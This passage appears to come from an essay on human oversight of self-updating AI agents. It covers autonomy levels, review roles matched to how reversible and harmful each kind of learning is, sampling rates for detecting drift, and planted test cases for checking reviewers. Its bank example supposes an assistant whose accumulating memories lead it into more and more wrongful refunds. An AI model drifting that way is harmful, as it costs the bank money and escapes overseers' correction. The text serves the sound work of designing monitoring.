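The order in which a reviewer sees things may also matter, since people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. In the bank example, the reviewer of a proposed memory could first read the customer's conversation and write down which customers the lesson should cover, and only then see the assistant's rule that every disputed transfer fee should lead to a refund. The reviewer would then notice much more easily that the rule differs from what they wrote.

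### Assigning review by stakes and reversibility

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes five levels of agent autonomy, each named after the role that remains for the user:

- Level 1, operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- Level 2, collaborator: both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences.
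- Level 4, approver: the agent works alone but needs the user's agreement for certain steps.
- Level 5, observer: the agent works without the user's involvement, and the user can watch it and stop it.

The essay treats the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent can still operate at level 1, which the essay describes as suitable for high-stakes work that requires expertise.

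The levels describe how an agent acts, but they also affect its informational autonomy. In one of the essay's examples, a user wants a report on generative AI use in the United States. At level 1, the user decides which reports to read and the agent summarises them. At level 3, the agent chooses the literature and checks its references with the user, so the same model has much more influence over what it learns.

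An agent doesn't need the same level for everything. To choose a level for each kind of learning, an overseer can ask how completely someone could undo a mistake and how much harm it could do before then. For the hospital assistant, the answers might look like this:

| What the assistant might learn or change | How easily staff can undo it | Possible harm | Person's role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
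| A doctor prefers short summaries | Delete the note | Minor inconvenience | Observer |
| Which articles from approved journals to read for a question | Search again, if nobody has acted on the answer | Usually small | Observer, with random checks |
| A new journal should join the approved list | Remove the journal and find the notes based on it | Many wrong answers | Consultant |
| A shared rule for handling retracted papers | Delete the rule and repair everything derived from it | Many wrong answers | Approver |
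| Which user corrections to include in the next training run | Restore the previous version, losing other improvements | A lasting change in behaviour | Collaborator |
| New guidance on drug doses | Staff can restore the guidance but may not be able to undo harm to patients | Death or serious injury | Operator |

The hospital should revise the table over time. It might move shared rules from approver to observer after a year in which reviewers found almost nothing to correct, provided it has evidence that the reviewers would have noticed mistakes. A new model or a major change to the memory system should usually move decisions back to closer review, because earlier results may no longer apply.

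Technical limits can also reduce how many decisions people have to make. With GPT-5, for example, Prudentia needed far fewer approvals than an ordinary agent because it hid untrusted text from the planner. An overseer should look for this kind of improvement before asking reviewers to work faster.

### How often people should look

Requiring frequent human approval can stop a harmful action before it happens, but it slows the agent and makes each request seem routine. Occasional checks avoid both problems but can miss gradual changes.

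Suppose the bank's assistant gives 2% of its refunds to customers who aren't entitled to them, and its accumulating memories raise this by half a percentage point each week. After six weeks the rate is 5%. A reviewer who checks 20 refunds a week would expect to find 0.4 wrong ones at the start and 1 at the end, a difference that could easily be chance.

With 200 checks a week, the expected number of wrong refunds found rises from 4 to 10. The usual variation at the start is about 2 in either direction, so 10 should attract attention. The comparison has to be with the rate at release, because a reviewer who compares each week only with the one before would expect just one more wrong refund each time, which is within the usual variation.

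Most of this work doesn't need a person. The bank could give the assistant the same 200 test cases every week, using a copy of its current memory, and have a program list the decisions that have changed. A person would read only those. Real refunds would still need some checking, because fixed cases can't include every new situation.

The bank also has to find out whether its reviewers notice mistakes. It could mix harmless test cases, such as a proposed memory that is clearly too broad, in with the real ones. If reviewers catch 12 out of 20, their measured success rate is 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. Several months of results would give a better estimate. The software must keep the test cases out of the assistant's memory and training data, or the assistant may learn from them.

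Suppose the hospital has ten hours of a pharmacist's time each week. If the two monitors in the earlier example produce 28 alerts, reviewing them takes about 2.3 hours. Twelve proposed changes at 15 minutes each take 3 hours, and 50 random checks at five minutes each take 4.2 hours. That leaves half an hour for planted cases. If the number of alerts then doubles, the pharmacist could spend half as long on each one, but would be more likely to approve something carelessly. The hospital would do better to find out why the alerts increased and restrict what the assistant can learn until the pharmacist has caught up.
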